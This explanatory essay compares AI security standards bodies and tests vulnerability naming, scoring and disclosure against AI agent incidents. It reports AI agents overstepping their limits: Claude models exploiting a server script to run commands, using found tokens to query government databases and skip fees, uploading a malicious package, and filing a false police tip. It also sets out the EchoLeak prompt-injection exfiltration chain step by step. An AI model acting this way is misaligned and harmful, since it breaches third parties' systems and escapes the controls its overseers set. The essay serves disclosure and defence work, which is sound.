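The bodies' work overlaps, for example, on how an agent should prove its identity. The MCP specification has rules on it, CoSAI published a paper on it in April 2026, NIST has consulted on it, and the CSAI Foundation has a framework for it. Within the alliance, Okta is writing sample code for agents that log in to business applications, and HPE contributes to a system for verifying a program's identity. A hospital that wants to let an agent schedule appointments would have to read all of these to learn which ones conflict.

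Some of the overlap is useful. A paper explains the problem, a specification lets products from different makers work together, and sample code saves each company from writing its own. Overlap is most wasteful among documents of the same type, especially when they give the same words different meanings.

On April 21, 2026, representatives of seven organizations met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to reduce fragmentation in AI security standards. The seven were OWASP (a nonprofit for software security), the training company SANS Institute, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from respected bodies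 and finds ten definitions of "AI risk".

MOSAIC's members agreed to share their plans, settle common definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and link their existing documents through a shared index called OpenCRE, which is already available in a test version. MOSAIC doesn't plan to write an eleventh document. As with the original CVE list, the index can succeed without anyone giving up their own document.

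A CVE entry names a particular flaw, so two analysts can usually establish whether they mean the same one. "Risk" is harder, since a bank may mean losses to itself while a regulator means harm to the public. An index can record that two documents use the word differently but can't reconcile the two meanings. To argue that MOSAIC is urgent, SANS cites its own survey, in which 27 percent of organizations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills. Conflicting guidance may or may not have caused those gaps, so the case for urgency is weaker than it looks.

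Coordination has improved in one respect, because OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance now sit on CoSAI's technical steering committee and can see its plans before it publishes. But MOSAIC's founders did not include the Linux Foundation or the Agentic AI Foundation, which controls the most widely used specification. Three months after the forum, NVIDIA launched another body, and SAFE joined CoSAI's October 2025 response framework as another document about AI incidents. CoSAI's framework helps a company respond to incidents and SAFE would spread the lessons from them, but a company would want both to use the same definition of an incident.

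### Seats, donated products and missing laboratories

Paying members have formal influence over several of the bodies. Top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation get a seat on its board. CoSAI's leading sponsors in January 2026 were EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Most of these companies sell AI systems, security products or advice on using them. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this influence is participation rather than capture. A board that publishes voluntary guidance on MCP has little power to hide its members' faults.

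The risk is greater where a body judges its members' products. The CSAI Foundation's leaderboards rank AI models and MCP servers, and it is inviting companies to join as founders and contributing members. A developer whose product ranked badly could threaten to leave. SAFE faces the same problem because it would have to examine its members' worst failures. The Linux Foundation says no vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, but the published principles do not yet explain how SAFE's governing body will represent each group or what happens when a finding embarrasses a drafter.

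Donated products influence a body less visibly. NVIDIA has contributed OpenShell, a program that limits what an agent can see and do. Okta's sample code runs agents inside OpenShell, Cisco's control software runs on top of it, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's models for security work. This may be good engineering, and anyone can copy and change OpenShell. But if the alliance's recommendations assume NVIDIA's harness, competitors will have to match its design, and the company that sells the "flight recorder" will have decided what it records. The warning sign would be a SAFE recommendation that only one member's product could satisfy.

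The alliance's members also share a policy position. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on them. NVIDIA sells chips for running models, so it gains when many companies can run their own. Moving to the Linux Foundation reduced NVIDIA's control but did not make the alliance neutral on this question. The foundation had published its own statement of support, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), on the day of the launch. If SAFE's reports showed that attackers were mostly using open models, the alliance would have to publish a finding that undercut its own campaign.

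That position helps explain why Anthropic has stayed out. The Stack reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the absence to concern about people using open-weight models as weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its principles match its commercial interest, as NVIDIA's do.

| Company | CoSAI | Agentic AI Foundation | Open Secure AI Alliance |
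|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founder | Founder | Not a member |
| Anthropic | Founder | Founder | Not a member |
| Google | Founder | Founder | Only through Wiz, a security company it owns |
| Microsoft | Founder | Founder | Member since the launch |
| Amazon | Founder | Founder | Joined August 4 |

Amazon and Visa joined within about a week of the launch, but in late October NVIDIA's member list still lacked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several smaller developers of AI models belong, including Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. The leading laboratories take part in other joint work on agent security, but they have stayed out of the one body that campaigns for open models, which is also the only one proposing that companies report what their agents did wrong. SAFE would lack the companies whose test agents caused the incidents that prompted it.

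### The case for vendor-led work

The bodies defend their makeup by arguing that vendors, who build the agents, see failures first and employ the engineers who can fix them. A security executive who needs to monitor agents this month can install Uber's code or read CoSAI's advice, while a formal standard may take years. Reavis argues that agents are spreading inside companies faster than security staff can keep track of them. The Linux Foundation says a neutral host lets competitors share work that none of them could sell as an advantage.

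NVIDIA argues more specifically that a few closed systems are a poor foundation for everyone's defense, because their owners decide who may use them and for what. Hugging Face's experience supports this. During an attack, its staff could not use the commercial tools and needed a model that nobody else could switch off. One incident can't establish how common the problem is, and closed providers could partly solve it by giving verified defenders fuller access. Still, NVIDIA's argument is better than the general claim that openness makes software safe, since OpenSSL and xz were open source and had serious security flaws.

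These arguments are strongest for tools and protocols. If a vendor donates a poor tool, users can inspect it, change it or ignore it. The success of MCP also shows that competitors will adopt a company's design once they trust that it can't be withdrawn or turned against them. The arguments are much weaker for letting vendors run an exchange for incident reports. Outsiders can't inspect a confidential report, and the companies analyzing it may compete with the company that filed it or hope to sell it a remedy.

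## Applying the older methods to AI agents

In January 2025 Aim Security, a startup, told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, chats and files. An outsider could steal a company's documents by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot had less freedom than the travel agent in the earlier example, since it could search and answer but could not send email on its own. The case is still a good test of the older methods, because Microsoft and Aim followed most of them.

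### How one email got past the safeguards

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's published research.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a routine business request. It asks the reader to compile confidential project files. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through because it seems to address a person.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal files, and the model reads everything as one text.
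3. The model obeys the email and writes an answer containing a link to the attacker's website, with the secret inside the address. Microsoft's software removed links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.
4. The answer presents the link as a picture. The employee's screen loads pictures automatically, so nobody has to click on anything.
5. Microsoft allowed pictures only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any outside page on request, so Teams delivered the secret to the attacker.

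The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken picture. Microsoft found no sign that attackers had used the flaw against customers.

### What the identifier names

Microsoft is a numbering authority, so it could assign the flaw an identifier itself. It reserved the identifier in April 2025 and published the record on June 11, the day Aim published its research. NVD, CISA and outside researchers have all used that identifier since. A few years earlier, the flaw might not have received one, because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

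GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft entered a dash for the affected version and tagged the flaw as belonging to a hosted service. A version number would mean little, since Microsoft can change Copilot for everyone at once. A company checking whether it lost documents instead needs to know when the flaw appeared and when Microsoft closed it, but the record gives neither date. Microsoft also classed the flaw under "injection", a broad category that includes attacks on databases, so the label doesn't help anyone find other prompt injections.

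The number of flaws is also unclear. A programmer could have repaired the link filter without touching the Teams service, so EchoLeak might have received several identifiers under the "independently fixable" test, but Microsoft issued only one. A single identifier suits customers, who care about the whole attack, but someone whose own software trusts the same Teams address gets no warning from it.

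Similar weaknesses recur in other companies' products. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in "a dozen different products". The CVE rules for shared code don't settle whether these count as one flaw or twelve, because the products may have the same weakness without sharing code.

| Where the weakness lies | Example | Who could issue an identifier |
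|---|---|---|
| One product | Copilot's filter missed an unusual link format | The product's maker |
| A model that many products use | One phrase makes the model ignore its instructions in both a travel agent and a hospital's scheduling agent | The model's developer |
| Models from many developers | Models can't reliably tell commands from data | Nobody in particular |
| A combination that a user set up | The traveler connected a hotel server to an email server with a broad token | Nobody, since no company shipped the combination |

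CVE already handles the first row. The second row resembles the picture code, with one entry for the model and notices from the makers of every product that contains it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could spread unnoticed to dozens of products. But the hospital may not know which model its scheduling agent uses, and the developer may change the model without announcing it.

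A CVE identifier for the third row would be permanent and would apply to almost every agent, so it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. That row belongs in a catalog of types of weakness. The fourth row calls for advice on safe settings, because the problem is how someone set up the agent rather than a flaw in the product. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) examined the limits of the CVE list before agents were common, by considering what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. EchoLeak suggests that the list works where a company controls the whole product and much less well elsewhere.

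### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft and NVD scored EchoLeak separately under CVSS version 3.1, and both found that an attacker needed no account, no special conditions and no help from the user.

| What the analysts rated | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity (altered data) | Low | None |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
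| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Changing only NVD's answer on whether the damage spread beyond Copilot would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a small loss of integrity would bring it to 9.3. Both answers on spreading are defensible. Copilot leaked files that belonged to other programs, which suggests that the damage spread, but it had permission to read those files, so they were arguably within its own sphere of control. The boundary is usually clearer for a conventional program. Microsoft gave its own product the higher score, so the gap isn't evidence that the vendor played down its flaws.

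Neither score reflects whose account the attacker reached. Copilot can read what the employee can read, so an email to a finance director could expose far more than an email to a trainee, yet the flaw has the same base score in both cases. The scale also has little room above Microsoft's 9.3. If Copilot could also have made payments, an analyst would probably have rated the loss of integrity as high, and the score would have risen only to 10. Customers can adjust a CVSS score for their own circumstances, but an agent's permissions may change every time someone connects another tool.

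OWASP has proposed a scoring system for this problem. It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, together with its AI Exchange project and the AIUC-1 standard for agents (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An unofficial guide, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, explains that the method starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds factors for the agent's circumstances, including how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors separate cases that CVSS would score similarly.

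| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | The travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Deep Research, connected to Gmail | An app with calendar, hotel and email tools |
| Independence | Answers when an employee asks | Carries out a research task over many steps | Books and pays after one approval |
| Tools | Reads email and files | Reads email and opens web pages | Reads and sends email, spends money |

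ShadowLeak was a flaw in OpenAI's research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft could leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's machines. Describing an agent by its independence and tools leaves out where it runs, which can determine whether a victim ever finds out about a theft.

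A more practical advantage of OWASP's proposal is that owners can act on the scores. They can often lower an agent's risk without waiting for a patch, by removing a tool or requiring approval for each payment. OWASP wants the scores to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or shut it down. When a scanner reports a 9.8 for the picture code, the software's owner can do little except install the update.

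But a score built on CVSS inherits the disagreements in the CVSS score, which differed by 1.8 points for EchoLeak, and each added factor requires another judgment. The vendor doesn't know which tools a customer has connected, and although the customer does, the small hospital's two technicians are unlikely to rescore an agent every time a doctor adds a calendar. Mell and colleagues showed how to test such a formula against expert rankings, and OWASP's formula should be tested the same way. Comparing its scores with actual losses would be better still, once there are enough incidents.

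Predictions of which flaws will be attacked are also a poor fit for hosted agents. On November 16, 2026, EPSS estimated a 7.2 percent chance that someone would try to exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, a higher score than about 94 percent of all flaws received. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier. Someone may still try the attack, but customers have nothing to fix.

### What "fixed" means

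Unlike an ordinary patch, Microsoft's May 2025 fix to Copilot protected every customer without their having to do anything, because Microsoft made the change on its own servers. The PHP project could not protect its users this way with its October 2026 fix.

Finding a repair that worked was harder. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found more problems in May. Some parts of EchoLeak had conventional remedies. Software can block every outside link, however it is written, and Microsoft can stop the Teams service from fetching strangers' pages. These repairs are like adding the missing size check to the picture code, which stops the doctored picture on the 500th try as reliably as on the first.

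No such remedy exists for a model's tendency to follow instructions in emails. Developers can filter suspicious wording, mark outside text as untrusted, and train models to resist these instructions. Each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent.

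| Share of attempts blocked | Attempts needed for an even chance of success | Chance that at least one of 500 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 69 | 99% |
| 99.9% | About 690 | 39% |
| 99.99% | About 6,900 | 5% |

These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of any product. They matter because emailing every employee of a 500-person company costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always blocks the same wording, sending it 500 times achieves nothing, and the table overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table suggests. Adding layers of defense also helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If the filter, the link remover, the click that a plain link requires and the list of approved addresses had each independently stopped 99 percent of attacks, only one email in 100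 million would have beaten all four. Aim's researchers beat them all with one email because they studied the safeguards and wrote the email to get past them.

A vendor that claims to have fixed a prompt injection should therefore specify what changed. Customers can rely on a claim like "The assistant can no longer load outside pictures," but "The assistant now resists this attack" should come with a measured failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that a defense fails less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a successful attack. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack tested. A shared body could usefully maintain such tests, since each vendor would otherwise choose its own.

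Some developers already plan for attacks that succeed. Klein, of Anthropic, told CyberScoop that "all models can be jailbroken", meaning that users can talk any model out of its safety rules, so the company also watches for suspicious activity. In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, but the same reasoning applies. If some attacks will succeed, the agent's owner needs to notice them and limit what they can reach.

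### Telling one maker or all of them

The disclosure of EchoLeak followed the traditional course. Aim reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it, and both published on the same day. But the process took about five months, longer than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline or Project Zero's 90-day one. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said this was on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and teach them about it. Vendors should need less time for this as they gain experience. OpenAI learned of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed it by early August.

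Aim held back its research until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, hoping that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up". Gruss worried especially about agents that use MCP and about Salesforce's Agentforce. By this account, other makers learned of the method at the same time as attackers. The timing of ShadowLeak makes that a real concern, because anyone who read Aim's research in June could have tried the same idea on OpenAI's agent for several weeks.

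CERT/CC can look for products that contain the picture code and contact their makers. No list exists of agents that share a weakness, and telling every maker in confidence would almost guarantee a leak. Willison's "lethal trifecta" offers a better way to find out who is exposed. It describes a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The travel agent meets all three conditions. A public notice could describe those conditions without giving the attacker's exact wording, and an owner could stop the attack by removing any one of them.

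Owners may also need more detail than CERT/CC has traditionally published. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends that disclosures of machine-learning flaws do more to inform users and include working demonstrations, because defenders can usually find a conventional flaw without exploiting it, while machine-learning systems are more likely to differ from one user to the next. A hospital could check its copy of the picture code by version number, but it might have to attack its own scheduling agent to learn whether an EchoLeak-style email works. Since attackers could use the published demonstrations too, a sensible compromise is to publish harmless test versions that try to leak a dummy file.

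FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that the Software Engineering Institute helped build, is meant to get a report of an AI flaw to several makers. Its developers surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations. According to *FLARE-AI*, people who find flaws often don't know what to report or where, so they fill in many different forms, and those who receive reports rarely pass them on. Sites faced a similar problem during the Morris worm, when users didn't know whom to tell. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* acknowledges that the system is still a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organizations. If a finder picks six makers and only one has signed up, the other five still need separate reports.

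### Permission to test

Outside testers found both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. In earlier decades, a researcher could buy a program and attack a copy at home. An agent usually runs on its maker's servers, so testing it means attacking a live service, often in breach of the terms of use. The maker can close the researcher's account or sue. Microsoft thanked Aim, a company that sells AI security, after it spent about three months looking for flaws in Copilot, but a student who reports an embarrassing flaw has less reason to expect the same response.

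In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed better ways for outsiders to report AI flaws, as part of a campaign that also seeks legal protection for testers. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, argued there that methods for handling conventional software flaws could be adapted for AI. FLARE-AI proposes extending coordinated disclosure beyond security. A tester could then report an agent that gives dangerous medical advice through the same channel as one that leaks documents.

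If a researcher tests the travel agent with a doctored hotel description, the test touches the app, the model, the hotel server and the email server, and each may have a different owner. The app maker can promise not to sue, but it cannot waive the hotel service's right to sue. The 2015 sharing law doesn't solve this, because it protects companies that share threat data. Possessing some kinds of evidence can also be a crime whatever the tester intended. *FLARE-AI* lists guidance for these "strict-liability cases" among five recurring difficulties.

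Companies have fair reasons to limit the protection. Careless tests can harm people who never agreed to them, as Anthropic's tests did in 2026. A workable rule would protect testers who use their own accounts and dummy data, stop once they have proved the flaw, and report it promptly. Aim's attack on Copilot could have met those conditions.

### Harm without an attacker

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page contained the police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which claimed the writer had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the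 model from logging in, buying things or sending anything harmful, but not from filling in forms.

No attacker was involved, and the police website worked as designed. There was no flaw to number, score or patch. The fault lay in the combination of model, instructions and web access, as in the last row of the naming table, but here one company had assembled all three.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
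|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip, which the police site's records mark as spam |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers what the model did |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police (October 8 by Anthropic's account) |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other unintended actions |

The false tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and notification took another nine. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had learned of the tip only from Anthropic, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was slight because a spam filter kept the tip from reaching investigators, but a different tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person.

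Traditional incident response starts when a victim notices a problem and asks for help, though CERT/CC sometimes noticed first. In this case, the victim had almost no chance of noticing. Only Anthropic could report the incident, because only it had the model's records, and it had an obvious reason to be reluctant. Others needed the information for different purposes.

| Who needed to know | Why | What Anthropic did |
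|---|---|---|
| The organization whose website the agent used | To discard false data or close a hole | Told the police and each government agency involved |
| The national government | To see whether several agencies had the same problem | Briefed the White House |
| Other developers | Their agents might have the same gap in their instructions | Published its report |
| The public | To judge how much freedom agents should have | Published its report, without naming the agencies |

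The other incidents in the report were more like break-ins. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed on a university's server, it found a script there that returned any file on request. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. It also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched a database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It reasonably withheld the agencies' names for security reasons and at the organizations' request, but this prevents outsiders from checking that assessment.

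A duty to report would need a broader trigger than unauthorized access. Under the draft SAFE scheme, the university case would clearly count, but the false tip might not, since anyone may fill in a public form. A better trigger would be any unapproved action that affects someone outside the company. Operators would then have to report many trivial cases, so telling the affected party should be quick and simple, with a fuller report required only for serious cases. A shared body could help the two sides reach each other, since a police department has no list of contacts at AI companies and Anthropic has no list of contacts for every town that runs a website. CERT/CC and FIRST already do this for conventional attacks.

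Incidents can be reported only after someone looks for them. In assessing earlier intrusions by its models, Anthropic stated that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, so anyone who checked the records could have found the evidence. Since October the company has kept its internal evaluations off the live internet while it checks its monitoring. It has also built a tool that blocked all the reported actions in testing. Like blocking one malicious email, this is limited evidence of protection, because the tool's makers knew those cases in advance and the next agent may do something else.

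### Ordinary software or something new?

One view is that agents are ordinary software and need ordinary controls, and EchoLeak supports much of it. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to security controls that the US government already requires of its own systems. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs, would have kept a stranger's email away from internal files. Controls on outgoing data would have stopped the link, and better records would have shown where the instruction came from. The old rule of listing what a program may do, instead of what it may not, could also have prevented the false tip, because an agent limited to reading pages could not have submitted anything. The holes that Claude found at the university and the two government sites were conventional mistakes by the people who ran them.

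But matching an attack to a control doesn't prove that the control will work. Reddy and Gujral concede that programmers cannot check natural language as strictly as a database query, so input validation is much weaker here. Least privilege conflicts with the reason people buy an assistant, since a Copilot that could not combine outside email with internal files would answer fewer questions. Anthropic describes the behavior in most of its October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Most programs stop when a restriction blocks them. An owner can still contain a persistent agent with conventional barriers, but has to assume that the agent will test them.

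The case for new institutions to secure AI agents is weak for EchoLeak, which Microsoft, Aim, NVD and the CVE list handled under existing arrangements. It is stronger for weaknesses shared by many makers' products, but FLARE-AI addresses those by extending coordinated disclosure, with help from the institute that has housed CERT/CC since 1988. Gruss makes a technical version of the case, arguing that agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process" and that the lasting cure is to redesign them. That redesign is a job for model developers, and no shared body can do it for them.

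Anthropic's incidents are the best argument for something new, because only the operator could detect the harm, and disclosing it would embarrass the operator. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the company's openness but said it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic has gone some way toward this. SecurityWeek reported that the company commissioned METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate its earlier cybersecurity incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside parties installed it.

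An outside investigator's account is better than a company's own. But Anthropic chose the investigator and set the terms, as vendors did under the evaluation schemes that Anderson criticized, and another developer could decline to bring one in. Developers would lose that choice if some body could demand their records after a serious incident. This could be an existing organization, but none of the shared-security bodies has that power now, and a voluntary association could get it only over members willing to grant it.
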